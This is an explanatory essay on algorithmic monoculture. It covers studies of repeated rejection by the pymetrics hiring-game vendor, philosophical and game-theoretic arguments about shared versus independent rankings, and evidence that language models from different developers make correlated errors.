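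An applicant for one of these positions plays 12 or 16 short games, which are meant to reveal traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and the vendor reuses the measurements from them if the person applies for another position within 330 days. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend".

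On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues count these as rejections because each position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for people to read. The researchers could not see what employers did with the recommendations.

The researchers found 42 models that were each used by more than one employer. An applicant scored twice by the same model on the same gameplay would get the same score, but this happened to very few people. Most of the findings therefore concern different models that share a vendor, a method and the applicant's stored gameplay. If an applicant played badly because they were tired, that gameplay could affect their applications to several employers for most of a year.

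### How often every position rejected the same person

To find how many people would be rejected everywhere they applied by chance, the researchers multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. For firms X, Y and Z, the product is the chance that three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected. The calculation allows for some positions being more selective than others, but it treats all applicants to a position as equally likely to succeed.

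Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation, as did 4 per cent of those who applied to ten. At every number of applications, the observed rate exceeded the rate expected if positions made their decisions independently, by far more than chance could explain. As a rough comparison, if every position independently rejected between 42 and 50 per cent of its applicants, between 3 and 6 per cent of people would be rejected by all four positions and at most 0.1 per cent by all ten.

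The two headline figures are based on very different numbers of people. More than 35,000 people applied to exactly four positions, so the 10 per cent represents over 3,500 of them. Only 522 applied to exactly ten, so the 4 per cent represents about 21. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, so they cannot be used to measure repeated rejection. Those who applied often may also be unusual, since people tend to stop applying once they find a job. That alone could raise the share of frequent applicants who are rejected everywhere.

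A simulation avoids this last problem. The researchers chose 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored gameplay through 495 of its models. This produced results for 939 applicants. Even the least successful of them received recommendations from 52 models, or about 11 per cent. So an applicant whom pymetrics rejected everywhere they applied could have succeeded somewhere else, but perhaps only in a distant city or an unrelated occupation.

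The researchers then restricted each person to a more realistic set of positions, made up of those the person had applied to and any that shared at least one applicant with those positions. The sets averaged 145 models. The researchers drew different numbers of models at random from each person's set. The share of people who failed with every model drawn first fell below 0.1 per cent at 25 models, whereas it would have done so at 10 if the decisions had been independent.

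That threshold is an average over all applicants, and the risk for the least successful is much higher. If the person with 52 recommendations chose at random among all 495 models, ten applications would all fail about one time in three, and 25 would all fail about 6 per cent of the time. A recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool a recruiter may consider, so getting an interview would usually take more applications.

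The study also looked for racial disparities. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a position shows adverse impact if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. The vendor's pooled figures passed this test. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3 per cent against Asian applicants. These positions received 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants, respectively. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. It also does not show that the same individuals were rejected repeatedly, because each position may have rejected different members of the group.

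### The comparison with 83,000 fictitious applications

Rejections might also cluster on the same people when employers do not share a vendor. To check this, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. The assumption that employers decide independently fit the results well. Among applicants with four applications, for example, 33.3 per cent were predicted to hear from no employer, and 28.9 per cent heard from none. Across all numbers of applications, the differences between predicted and actual results were no larger than chance would produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, takes the contrast with pymetrics to suggest that "market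 concentration matters".

Kline and colleagues invented the applicants in the earlier experiment to measure discrimination, and drew each one's name, age, school, work history and résumé layout at random. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), which uses the same experiment, reports that they assigned these characteristics independently for each applicant. They generally did not send the same complete application to several firms, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues had to construct repeat applicants. They treated applications as the same person's if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and a few other details, such as an associate degree or membership of a club.

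Applications that matched in this way could have quite different work histories, so the constructed applicants had hardly any lasting strengths or weaknesses for employers to agree about. Even if all 108 firms had used the same algorithm to judge work histories, its decisions on one constructed person's applications would have been nearly independent, because each application contained a different history.

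The few characteristics that stayed the same had little effect. Employers contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23.0 per cent of those with distinctively Black names. The average gap for age was smaller, and the gap for gender was not significant. If half the applicants belonged to each racial group and nothing else about them mattered, the racial gap would raise the share whom all four employers ignored from 33.27 to 33.31 per cent. The 318 constructed people with four applications are too few to detect such a difference.

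The experiment also bypassed the stage of hiring that pymetrics handles. When an employer required a personality test or similar assessment, Kline and colleagues filled in answers that were certain to pass. Their data therefore could not show whether a vendor's test was rejecting the same real people at dozens of firms.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment made the résumés equally appealing, along with other differences, such as its restriction to entry-level jobs. They still suggest that the excess rejection may be distinctive of centralized algorithmic assessment. The comparison cannot support this suggestion, because the fictitious applicants' results would have been nearly independent with or without a shared algorithm. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how much of the excess at pymetrics comes from the shared vendor and how much from real differences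 among applicants.

Differences among applicants could explain many of the cases in which every employer rejects the same person. Suppose that half of all applicants each have a 67 per cent chance of rejection at any position, the other half have a 23 per cent chance, and every employer judges them independently. The average rejection rate is then 45 per cent, and about 10 per cent of people with four applications are rejected everywhere, as in the pymetrics data. At ten applications, this split gives less than 1 per cent, well below the observed 4 per cent, but adding a small group whom almost every employer rejects would close the gap. We therefore cannot tell from rejection rates alone whether employers share an algorithm or separately reach the same decisions. The calculation also does not show that the rejected people were worse at the jobs.

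The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance at work. In *Q&A*, Smith's (2026) interview with them for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana said, "There is no causal evidence in our paper."

### Separating the applicant from the algorithm

Simulations can present the same applicants to different recruiters. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models from different developers choose between pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. For every pair, they varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age, but kept that candidate's qualifications the same. They counted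 a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more often than not.

The models excluded 5.6 per cent of candidates before post-training and 17.3 per cent afterwards. Ten coin tosses per candidate would exclude about 1 per cent. Bone and colleagues then separated the agreement that came from similar reactions to race, gender and age from the agreement that came from everything else about the candidates. Post-training raised the average correlation between two models by 0.09 for the first part and 0.38 for the second. The post-trained models' decisions also depended more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy, so Bone and colleagues think most of the extra agreement probably reflects better selection.

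Shared bias still affected who was excluded, with a rate of 14.5 per cent for younger candidates and 20.1 per cent for older ones with the same qualifications. The method cannot show that the rest of the agreement was sound, because "everything else" includes any mistaken preference the models share, such as favouring certain job titles. A simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model, but the simulation did not account for who was suited to the job.

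Real hiring data could separate the explanations if the same people faced different tests. Researchers could have one group of applicants take several vendors' assessments for the same positions, then check whether two models reject the same person more often when they come from the same vendor. Any extra overlap within a vendor would come from its methods or its stored measurements, since the applicants and jobs would be the same. If some applicants replayed the games before each application, researchers could then measure how much of the overlap comes from reusing old results. An experiment with fictitious applicants could also work if each complete résumé went unchanged to many firms, some of which shared a vendor.

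These comparisons would not show whether the rejections were mistakes, because vendors can agree on a good judgement or share a bad one. To find out, employers would have to hire some of the people the models reject. Bana advises them to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare. If people whom many models had rejected did the job as well as those the models had recommended, their repeated rejections would be correlated errors. If they did markedly worse, much of the homogenization would be agreement about who was suited to the work. Whether being shut out everywhere could still wrong them is a separate question, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss.

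## Whether failing together is worse than failing separately

Suppose the extra rejections in the pymetrics data were all mistakes. Their falling on the same people would not automatically make them worse, since ten wrong rejections are still ten whether they fall on one person or on ten. Premise 2 therefore requires a reason why the distribution of mistakes matters as well as their number. Critics of monoculture have offered three reasons: it may shut some people out of everything, lower the overall quality of decisions, and prevent anyone from discovering what the shared system overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan reject the first and give some weight to the other two.

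### Being shut out everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made the best-known argument about exclusion in 2022. They concede that an employer who turns someone down for a silly reason usually doesn't wrong that person. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing badly, but applicants have no right to an employer who pursues its own interests efficiently. However, when the same criteria govern a whole sector, they can shut a person out of most jobs or most loans, which damages that person's life so much that it needs a justification. A criterion that helps employers find good workers provides some justification, though perhaps not enough, and one that doesn't help provides none. Creel and Hellman call a system with this reach an "algorithmic leviathan".

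Critics who object to the repetition of silly errors, rather than to their silliness, propose breaking up the repetition by using different models. Machine learning often produces several models that are equally accurate but wrong about different people. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified, and that one model misses only Juan while another misses only Alice. If every employer uses the model that misses Juan, he never gets an interview. If each employer picks one of the two models at random for each application, Juan and Alice each get through about half the time, with no loss of accuracy and no need for a human judge.

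In an unpublished paper that Hedden and Raghavan summarise, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, a moral theory that asks whether the people an arrangement burdens could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer's software screens out could reasonably reject monoculture, provided that some alternative would impose little burden and would reduce this kind of exclusion rather than move it to other people. In a talk abstract for MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), she contrasts monoculture with human decision-making, where mistakes are also inevitable but "typically heterogenous". This claim is close to premise 3, and she offers no evidence for it in the abstract.

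In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. Fishkin illustrates it with a society in which warriors get all the wealth and esteem, and a contest at age 16 decides who becomes one. Even if the contest is accurate and every child gets the same training, a child whose talent is for music has no way to do well. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar rather than a mild preference. Software that rejects most applicants for many employers is severe in both respects. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can justify intervention even when the test itself is legitimate.

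They then ask what has to vary. They consider the algorithms' components, the criteria, the decision-making processes and the decision-makers, but conclude that the only requirement is for many different kinds of people to have a variety of chances to get what they value. The other kinds of variety are useful only as means to this. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year. This society has one decision-maker and one criterion, yet it provides the variety of opportunity they care about. So even these critics of monoculture do not object to a single algorithm as such.

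### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who go without one. They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with firm 1 choosing first. Someone who knows nothing about the algorithms should treat every ranking as equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last. If the firms use separate rankings, there are 36 possible pairs, and C goes without a job in 12 of them, so the probability is one-third either way.

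Even with separate rankings, neither firm hires C in 12 of the 36 pairs. Both firms put C last in only four of those pairs, and at least one firm places C higher in the other eight. For example, if firm 1's order is A, C, B and firm 2's is B, C, A, both firms consider C the second-best candidate, but firm 1 hires A and firm 2 hires B.

The same reasoning applies to social groups. A single algorithm is more likely to put a whole group at the bottom than 90 separate algorithms are to all do so, but separate algorithms can exclude the group in many other ways. Hedden and Raghavan accept that whether monoculture or polyculture is more likely to exclude a group depends on what one knows about the algorithms. If every available algorithm had an extreme bias against some group, though not always the same one, monoculture would certainly exclude a group, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm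 had such a bias, only polyculture could exclude a whole group.

Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, show how a market keeps the total number of hires constant. Firms that score applicants independently must set a higher cut-off than firms that share one score, because each applicant has many chances of a high score and the firms would otherwise hire too many people. In their model, monoculture also has some benefits for applicants. Anyone whose score passes the cut-off gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite, whereas under polyculture many people have to settle for a firm they like less. Sending more applications also stops being an advantage, which matters if richer applicants can afford to send more.

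Hedden and Raghavan reject the objection that polyculture at least gives everyone a chance, while a shared ranking decides each person's outcome in advance. They doubt that fairness requires giving weaker candidates a chance, and argue that the objection fails even if fairness does require this. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90 and 10 per cent, a system that gives them 100 and 0 is closer to this than one that gives them 50 each.

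Even if monoculture leaves the same number of people without work, it could be worse over time if it leaves out the same people every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work, and that when a shared ranking puts a different person last, a different person goes without work. Separate rankings can change completely and still leave out the same person. If firm 1 ranks three applicants A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, each firm hires its first choice and B is left out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B is left out again. How much changes in a shared ranking help applicants depends on how quickly they happen, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for most of a year.

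### Loans, diagnoses and other goods without a fixed total

The fixed-number reply is weaker for loans. Suppose three lenders each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, on average only 1 applicant is refused by all three, and the other 999 can borrow from someone. If they share a score, all three refuse the same 100, and only 900 can borrow. Hedden and Raghavan expect this difference to disappear because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. If there is only enough for 900 loans, independent lenders must raise their cut-offs until 100 people go without. But if lenders can raise more money when they find more good borrowers, monoculture leaves more people without a loan.

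The reply doesn't apply to diagnosis, because hospitals don't have a fixed number of tumours to diagnose. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They also accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people where one person can receive the same good repeatedly, as when every film festival gives its acting prize to the same actor. Even in hiring, the number of people hired can fall temporarily if firms with the same ranking all pursue the same few candidates and some of their searches fail.

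Where the total really is fixed, the remaining question is whether monoculture leaves out the wrong people more often.

### How a better shared ranking can produce worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can leave out the wrong people more often even when the shared ranking is more accurate than the firms' private ones. To illustrate, suppose candidates A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. Two firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking. Each firm uses either a private ranking, independent of the other firm's, or a shared one, identical for every firm that uses it.

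The probability that a ranking comes out in a given order is proportional to q raised to the number of pairs that order puts the wrong way round, so a lower q means a more accurate ranking. Private rankings have a q of 0.5 and the shared ranking has a q of 0.46.

| Order | Pairs the wrong way round | Probability, private | Probability, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
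| B, A, C | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% |

A private ranking puts A first 57.1 per cent of the time, B 28.6 per cent and C 14.3 per cent, so the firm that chooses first using one hires someone worth 1.429 on average. With the shared ranking, the average is 1.472.

The firm that chooses second has to take what is left. If both firms use the shared ranking, it gets the runner-up. A and C are equally likely to be the runner-up, so the average value is exactly 1, and it would be 1 however accurate the ranking was. If both firms use private rankings, the second firm compares the two remaining candidates afresh:

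- If A has gone, it prefers B to C two-thirds of the time, for an average value of 0.667.
- If B has gone, it prefers A to C 76.2 per cent of the time, for an average value of 1.524.
- If C has gone, it prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, for an average value of 1.667.

Weighting these by how often the first firm hires each candidate gives 1.054. The two hires are therefore worth a total of 2.483 (1.429 + 1.054) with private rankings and 2.472 (1.472 + 1) with the shared one. Sharing improves the first hire by 0.043 but makes the second worse by 0.054. The main harm is that both firms overlook the best candidate more often, 12.7 per cent of the time instead of 11.6 per cent.

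The firms would still choose to share. The table gives a firm's average result, allowing for the random order.

| This firm's ranking | Other firm uses a private ranking | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 1.2415 | 1.2288 |
| Shared | 1.2766 | 1.2358 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.2358 each, although they would have got 1.2415 each if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow every driver down. The total is highest, at about 2.505, when one firm uses the shared ranking and the other uses a private one, but neither firm wants to use the private one.

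### Why the result holds, and how large the loss is

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee that has ranked the candidates, hired its favourite and now needs a second person. It can take the runner-up or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates again. In their example, the second hire has an average value of 1.054 with a new ranking of the same accuracy, compared with 1 from the old list.

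Their theorem requires, first, that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. It also requires that the firm choosing second does better if its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm prefers whatever its rival does, but when both firms use it, they are worse off in total than if both had used private rankings.

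The proof starts with a shared ranking that is only as accurate as a private one. A firm whose rival uses the shared ranking would then rather have a private one, because it benefits from a fresh look. As the shared ranking improves, this preference weakens until the firm does equally well with either ranking against a rival that uses the shared one. But the firm would do better still if both it and its rival had private rankings, because the less accurate rival would leave better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain by giving up the shared ranking together. If the shared ranking improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers it, but their total is still lower than if both used private rankings.

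In the example, the private ranking puts A first 57.1 per cent of the time. The shared ranking must put A first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time for sharing to be the better choice for each firm but worse for the two together than private rankings. Below that narrow range at least one firm would keep a private ranking, and above it sharing produces better hires than two private rankings.

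The loss is also small, at less than half a per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent in another example with three candidates, and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in an example with three firms. Losses can be more serious if some candidates would cost more than they produce, because the total can then be positive with the best arrangement and negative when every firm shares an algorithm.

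The result also depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. The two conditions always hold for the Mallows model, the type of ranking used here. But in Plackett-Luce, another standard model, taking the runner-up on an old list is exactly as good as ranking the remaining candidates again. Monoculture then has no effect on the quality of hires, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking.

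All of this assumes the private rankings are independent. Hedden and Raghavan object that human evaluators share prejudices, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent. In the example, the benefit would disappear if the two firms' private rankings were identical about one time in five and independent otherwise, because their total would fall to 2.472, the same as with the shared ranking.

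### Many firms, and the shape of the errors

The benefit of separate judgements can be far larger in a big market. Peng and Garg model many firms that together have fewer places than there are applicants. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus random noise. Under monoculture, all firms share one noisy score per applicant, so some excellent people miss out however many firms there are. Under polyculture, each firm's score has its own noise, and an applicant gets a job if their highest score passes the cut-off. As the number of firms grows, the firms come to hire only the best applicants, even though each firm's judgement is as noisy as before and the firms never exchange information.

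This works because the best of many scores can be more predictable than a single score. Suppose the noise in each score is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.29 in a single score but only about 0.04 in the best of 25. Nearly everyone's best score includes a boost close to 0.5, so differences between best scores mostly reflect differences in true value.

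The result reverses if extreme errors are common enough. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, prove that with long-tailed noise, in which a few scores are wildly wrong, a large market with independent judgements chooses people uniformly at random. This happens because an applicant's best score mostly reflects whether some firm greatly overrated them. The value of independent judgement therefore depends on the kind of errors judges make. If a few managers occasionally overrate a hopeless candidate, having more managers assess each candidate may not improve hiring.

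Peng and Garg also tested their predictions with simple models trained on American census records. Five simulated firms each filled 1,000 places by trying to pick people with high incomes. In 47 of 50 comparisons using data from Texas, the firms chose more accurately with five different models than if they had all used the best of the five. In data from California, this happened in only 19 of 50 comparisons, although using different models beat the average result from sharing one model in 44.

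### A limit on the loss when firms can choose

Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must use a shared system with one in which none does. If firms could choose, they would have a reason to seek a second opinion when the shared system missed good people. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on the harm when firms can choose. With any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, the best possible arrangement produces at most twice the total value of an arrangement that no firm wants to leave.

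Under the arrangement that the firms settle into, the people they would hire under the best arrangement fall into two groups. Some have already gone to another firm by the time the firm that would have hired them chooses, so their value is already part of the actual total. The others are still available. A firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement and get at least the value of these people on average, so it must already be getting at least that much without switching. One of the two groups accounts for at least half the value of the best arrangement, so the firms' actual total is at least half the best total.

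The proof requires that no candidate has a negative value. It also requires that each ranking is at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, wherever it places the others. Bias can violate this second condition. If the correct order could be as little as 80 per cent as likely as the incorrect one, the limit would rise from 2 to about 2.6. If rankings could be wrong in any way, the loss could grow in proportion to the number of firms.

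Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in markets like this. A guarantee against losing more than half the value is weak by itself, but it describes the worst case, and the known examples with ordinary errors lose only a few per cent. In their own worst-case example, firms choose between two shared rankings, and private judgement isn't involved. Every firm picks the ranking that reliably finds one excellent candidate, although the other would have led them to two. The guarantee also protects only firms that have an alternative. If no one can still assess candidates without the shared system, firms cannot switch to a private ranking when that would be better for them.

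### What nobody tries

Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection concerns learning. A hiring platform that shows recruiters only the candidates it currently rates highest may never correct its rating of someone it has underrated, because nobody hires that person and sees how well they work. If firms judge candidates separately, one of them may hire that person.

Hedden and Raghavan study this with bandit problems, in which people repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and see the reward only for the option they choose. In their model, everyone is greedy, always choosing the option that looks best at the time. If the better of two options happens to do badly at first, greedy people may abandon it and never learn of their mistake.

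Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier choices and rewards. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, plus a few initial results that everyone shares. Suppose that, given those initial results, each group has a 20 per cent chance of settling permanently on the worse option. A single group's records will then favour the wrong option 20 per cent of the time, but four groups will all settle on it only 0.16 per cent of the time (0.2⁴). If even one group settles on the better option, the combined records will eventually show which is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is always more likely to leave society with misleading records, and their simulations of 1,000 choices show the same pattern.

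This result is about what someone with all the records could learn. The groups don't see one another's results, so each still has a 20 per cent chance of being stuck with the worse option. Separate judgement makes it possible to learn which option is better, but people benefit only if somebody compares the groups.

Hiring differs because two firms cannot employ the same person at once, so some must try candidates lower on the list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation, in which firms chose among 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds and everyone saw how the people hired had performed. Under monoculture, all firms began with the same five observations of each candidate, while under polyculture each firm had its own five. Firms made better hires under polyculture over the whole period and misclassified fewer candidates at the end. Part of this advantage may come from the extra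 information, since ten firms with separate observations start with ten times as many as ten firms sharing one set. A single system that pooled all those observations made even better hires.

This problem may be less severe in practice, for several reasons. Large platforms such as Google and Netflix already experiment by showing some results that they do not rate highest. Algorithms can also raise the scores of options they are uncertain about. Hedden and Raghavan cite work by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, who found in one large company's hiring data that an algorithm of this kind chose a more demographically diverse set of candidates than algorithms that took the highest estimates. Even without deliberate experiments, a shared system can learn enough if people's tastes vary enough, or if a small share of people enjoy risk or ignore its recommendations. This is a reason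 to keep some people choosing for themselves, though a small minority might be enough.

### When simultaneous errors cost more

Zewe (2026), in *The effects of an “algorithmic monoculture” depend on the details*, reports Hedden's view that it is hard to say in general whether monoculture is harmful, because the answer depends on the domain and the algorithm's accuracy. It also depends on how the damage grows when many errors happen at once, which average hiring quality does not measure.

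Suppose that 100 hospitals each depend on a diagnostic system that breaks down on one day in 100. If the systems are separate and fail independently, an average of one hospital is affected per day, and the chance that ten or more are affected on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all the hospitals use the same system, all 100 are affected on one day in 100 and none on the other days. The average number of hospitals affected per day is the same in both cases, but the average harm may differ.

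| How the cost of a day's breakdowns grows | Average daily cost, separate systems | Average daily cost, shared system |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of hospitals affected | 1 | 1 |
| With the square of that number | 1.99 | 100 |
| A fixed cost of 1 on any day with a breakdown | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Failing together is worse when each additional simultaneous failure does more damage than the one before. This is likely if the people affected by a single failure can turn to something that still works. If one hospital's system breaks down, its neighbours can take its urgent cases, but if every hospital's system breaks down, there is nowhere to send them. It is also likely if failures spread. A few lenders who misjudge their borrowers may go bankrupt without much effect on anyone else, but if many lenders make this mistake at once, they can cut off credit to sound businesses and cause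 further defaults.

A shared system can make up for this by failing less often, but it may have to be much more reliable. If harm grows with the square of the number affected, the shared system in the example could fail only about once in 5,000 days to do no more harm on average than separate systems that each fail once in 100 days.

If each error harms one person and the harm doesn't spread, the timing of the errors doesn't change the total harm. A hundred hospitals that each misread one patient's scan harm a hundred patients, whether on the same day or over a year. But if two readers look at the same scan, nearly all the damage comes from the tumours that both miss. Premise 2 is therefore strongest where one judge checks another's work and a single correct answer is enough to prevent the harm.

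Failing together can be better when the main difficulty is finding and repairing the fault. If a hundred hospitals have the same problem on the same morning, they will probably notice it, and one repair may fix them all, whereas a hundred different faults need separate repairs. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many. This advantage depends on someone noticing the failure. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the small loss of quality in their model could continue indefinitely, because no sudden breakdown would draw attention to it.

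## How far AI systems from different developers make the same mistakes

In tests on hundreds of language models, models from rival developers made the same mistakes far more often than independent models would. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from questions that anyone would find hard. The results mostly support Premise 1, that similar models fail together, as shared ones do. If the premise is right, a hospital that uses one AI system to check another from a different developer can expect the two to make many of the same mistakes.

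### Identical wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

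Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60 per cent of the time on average. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7 per cent, but the models picked the same wrong option 42.3 per cent of the time. Almost every pair exceeded the chance rate.

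This matters to anyone who relies on disagreement between two models to detect errors. At the HELM rate, the models would give the same wrong answer to 60 of every 100 questions that both get wrong, so comparing their answers would miss those errors. If they chose their wrong answers at random, it would miss 33. The measure leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it cannot be converted into a phi coefficient or an effective number of votes.

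Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often than two from different developers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after accounting for a common developer. When one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate than average, the pair shared wrong answers more often, by 1.4 points on Hugging Face and about 5.5 on HELM.

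A developer's name can also be a poor guide to a model's origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore built a similarity measure that subtracts this agreement. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

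similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 9 per cent. They pick the same wrong option on a third of that 9 per cent, so they agree by chance on 52 per cent of the questions. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, which is halfway between 52 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model that narrowly prefers A counts as close to one that narrowly prefers B.

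Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The models' mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two papers are not fully independent evidence because both use data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

Models can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated, if they also become more accurate. Suppose two models are each wrong 30 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both are then wrong on 15.3 per cent of cases. If later versions are each wrong 10 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on only 6.4 per cent. But when one of the later models is wrong, the other is also wrong 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent, so checking one model against the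 other catches a smaller share of the remaining errors.

Similarity also affects how models mark each other's work. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B acted as judge, it accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the smaller Qwen model had scored lower than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the questions, with 41 per cent against 51. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the marked models' accuracy.

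### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's panel of nine models, which was worth about 2.2 independent votes, came from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as the right answer.

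The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the best model beat the panel by 84.2 per cent to 77.7 and by 91.2 to 88.7. But Kohli needed the right answers to identify the best model, and someone who consults a panel usually does not have them. For that person, the fairer comparison is with the average member, which was right on about 67.5 per cent of the first set, so the panel gave some protection against choosing a poor judge.

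Together, the nine models were far less reliable than nine independent judges would be. In a simulation where the models made their typical mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94 per cent of the time. In reality, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

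Changes to the panel did not help much. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.9, apparently because the best models got the same hard items wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by an estimate of each judge's typical mistakes, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and the simulation.

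A panel with a low effective number of votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test of AI-generated labels for online shopping, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge.

Kohli also reports 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes for people on the three sets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The human figures come from simulated annotators. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels from the pooled human answers and treated each as a different annotator's answer. If 70 of the 100 people had chosen "neutral", each simulated annotator had a 70 per cent chance of choosing it, whatever the others chose. The simulated annotators therefore answer each item independently, and their errors correlate only because some items divided people more than others.

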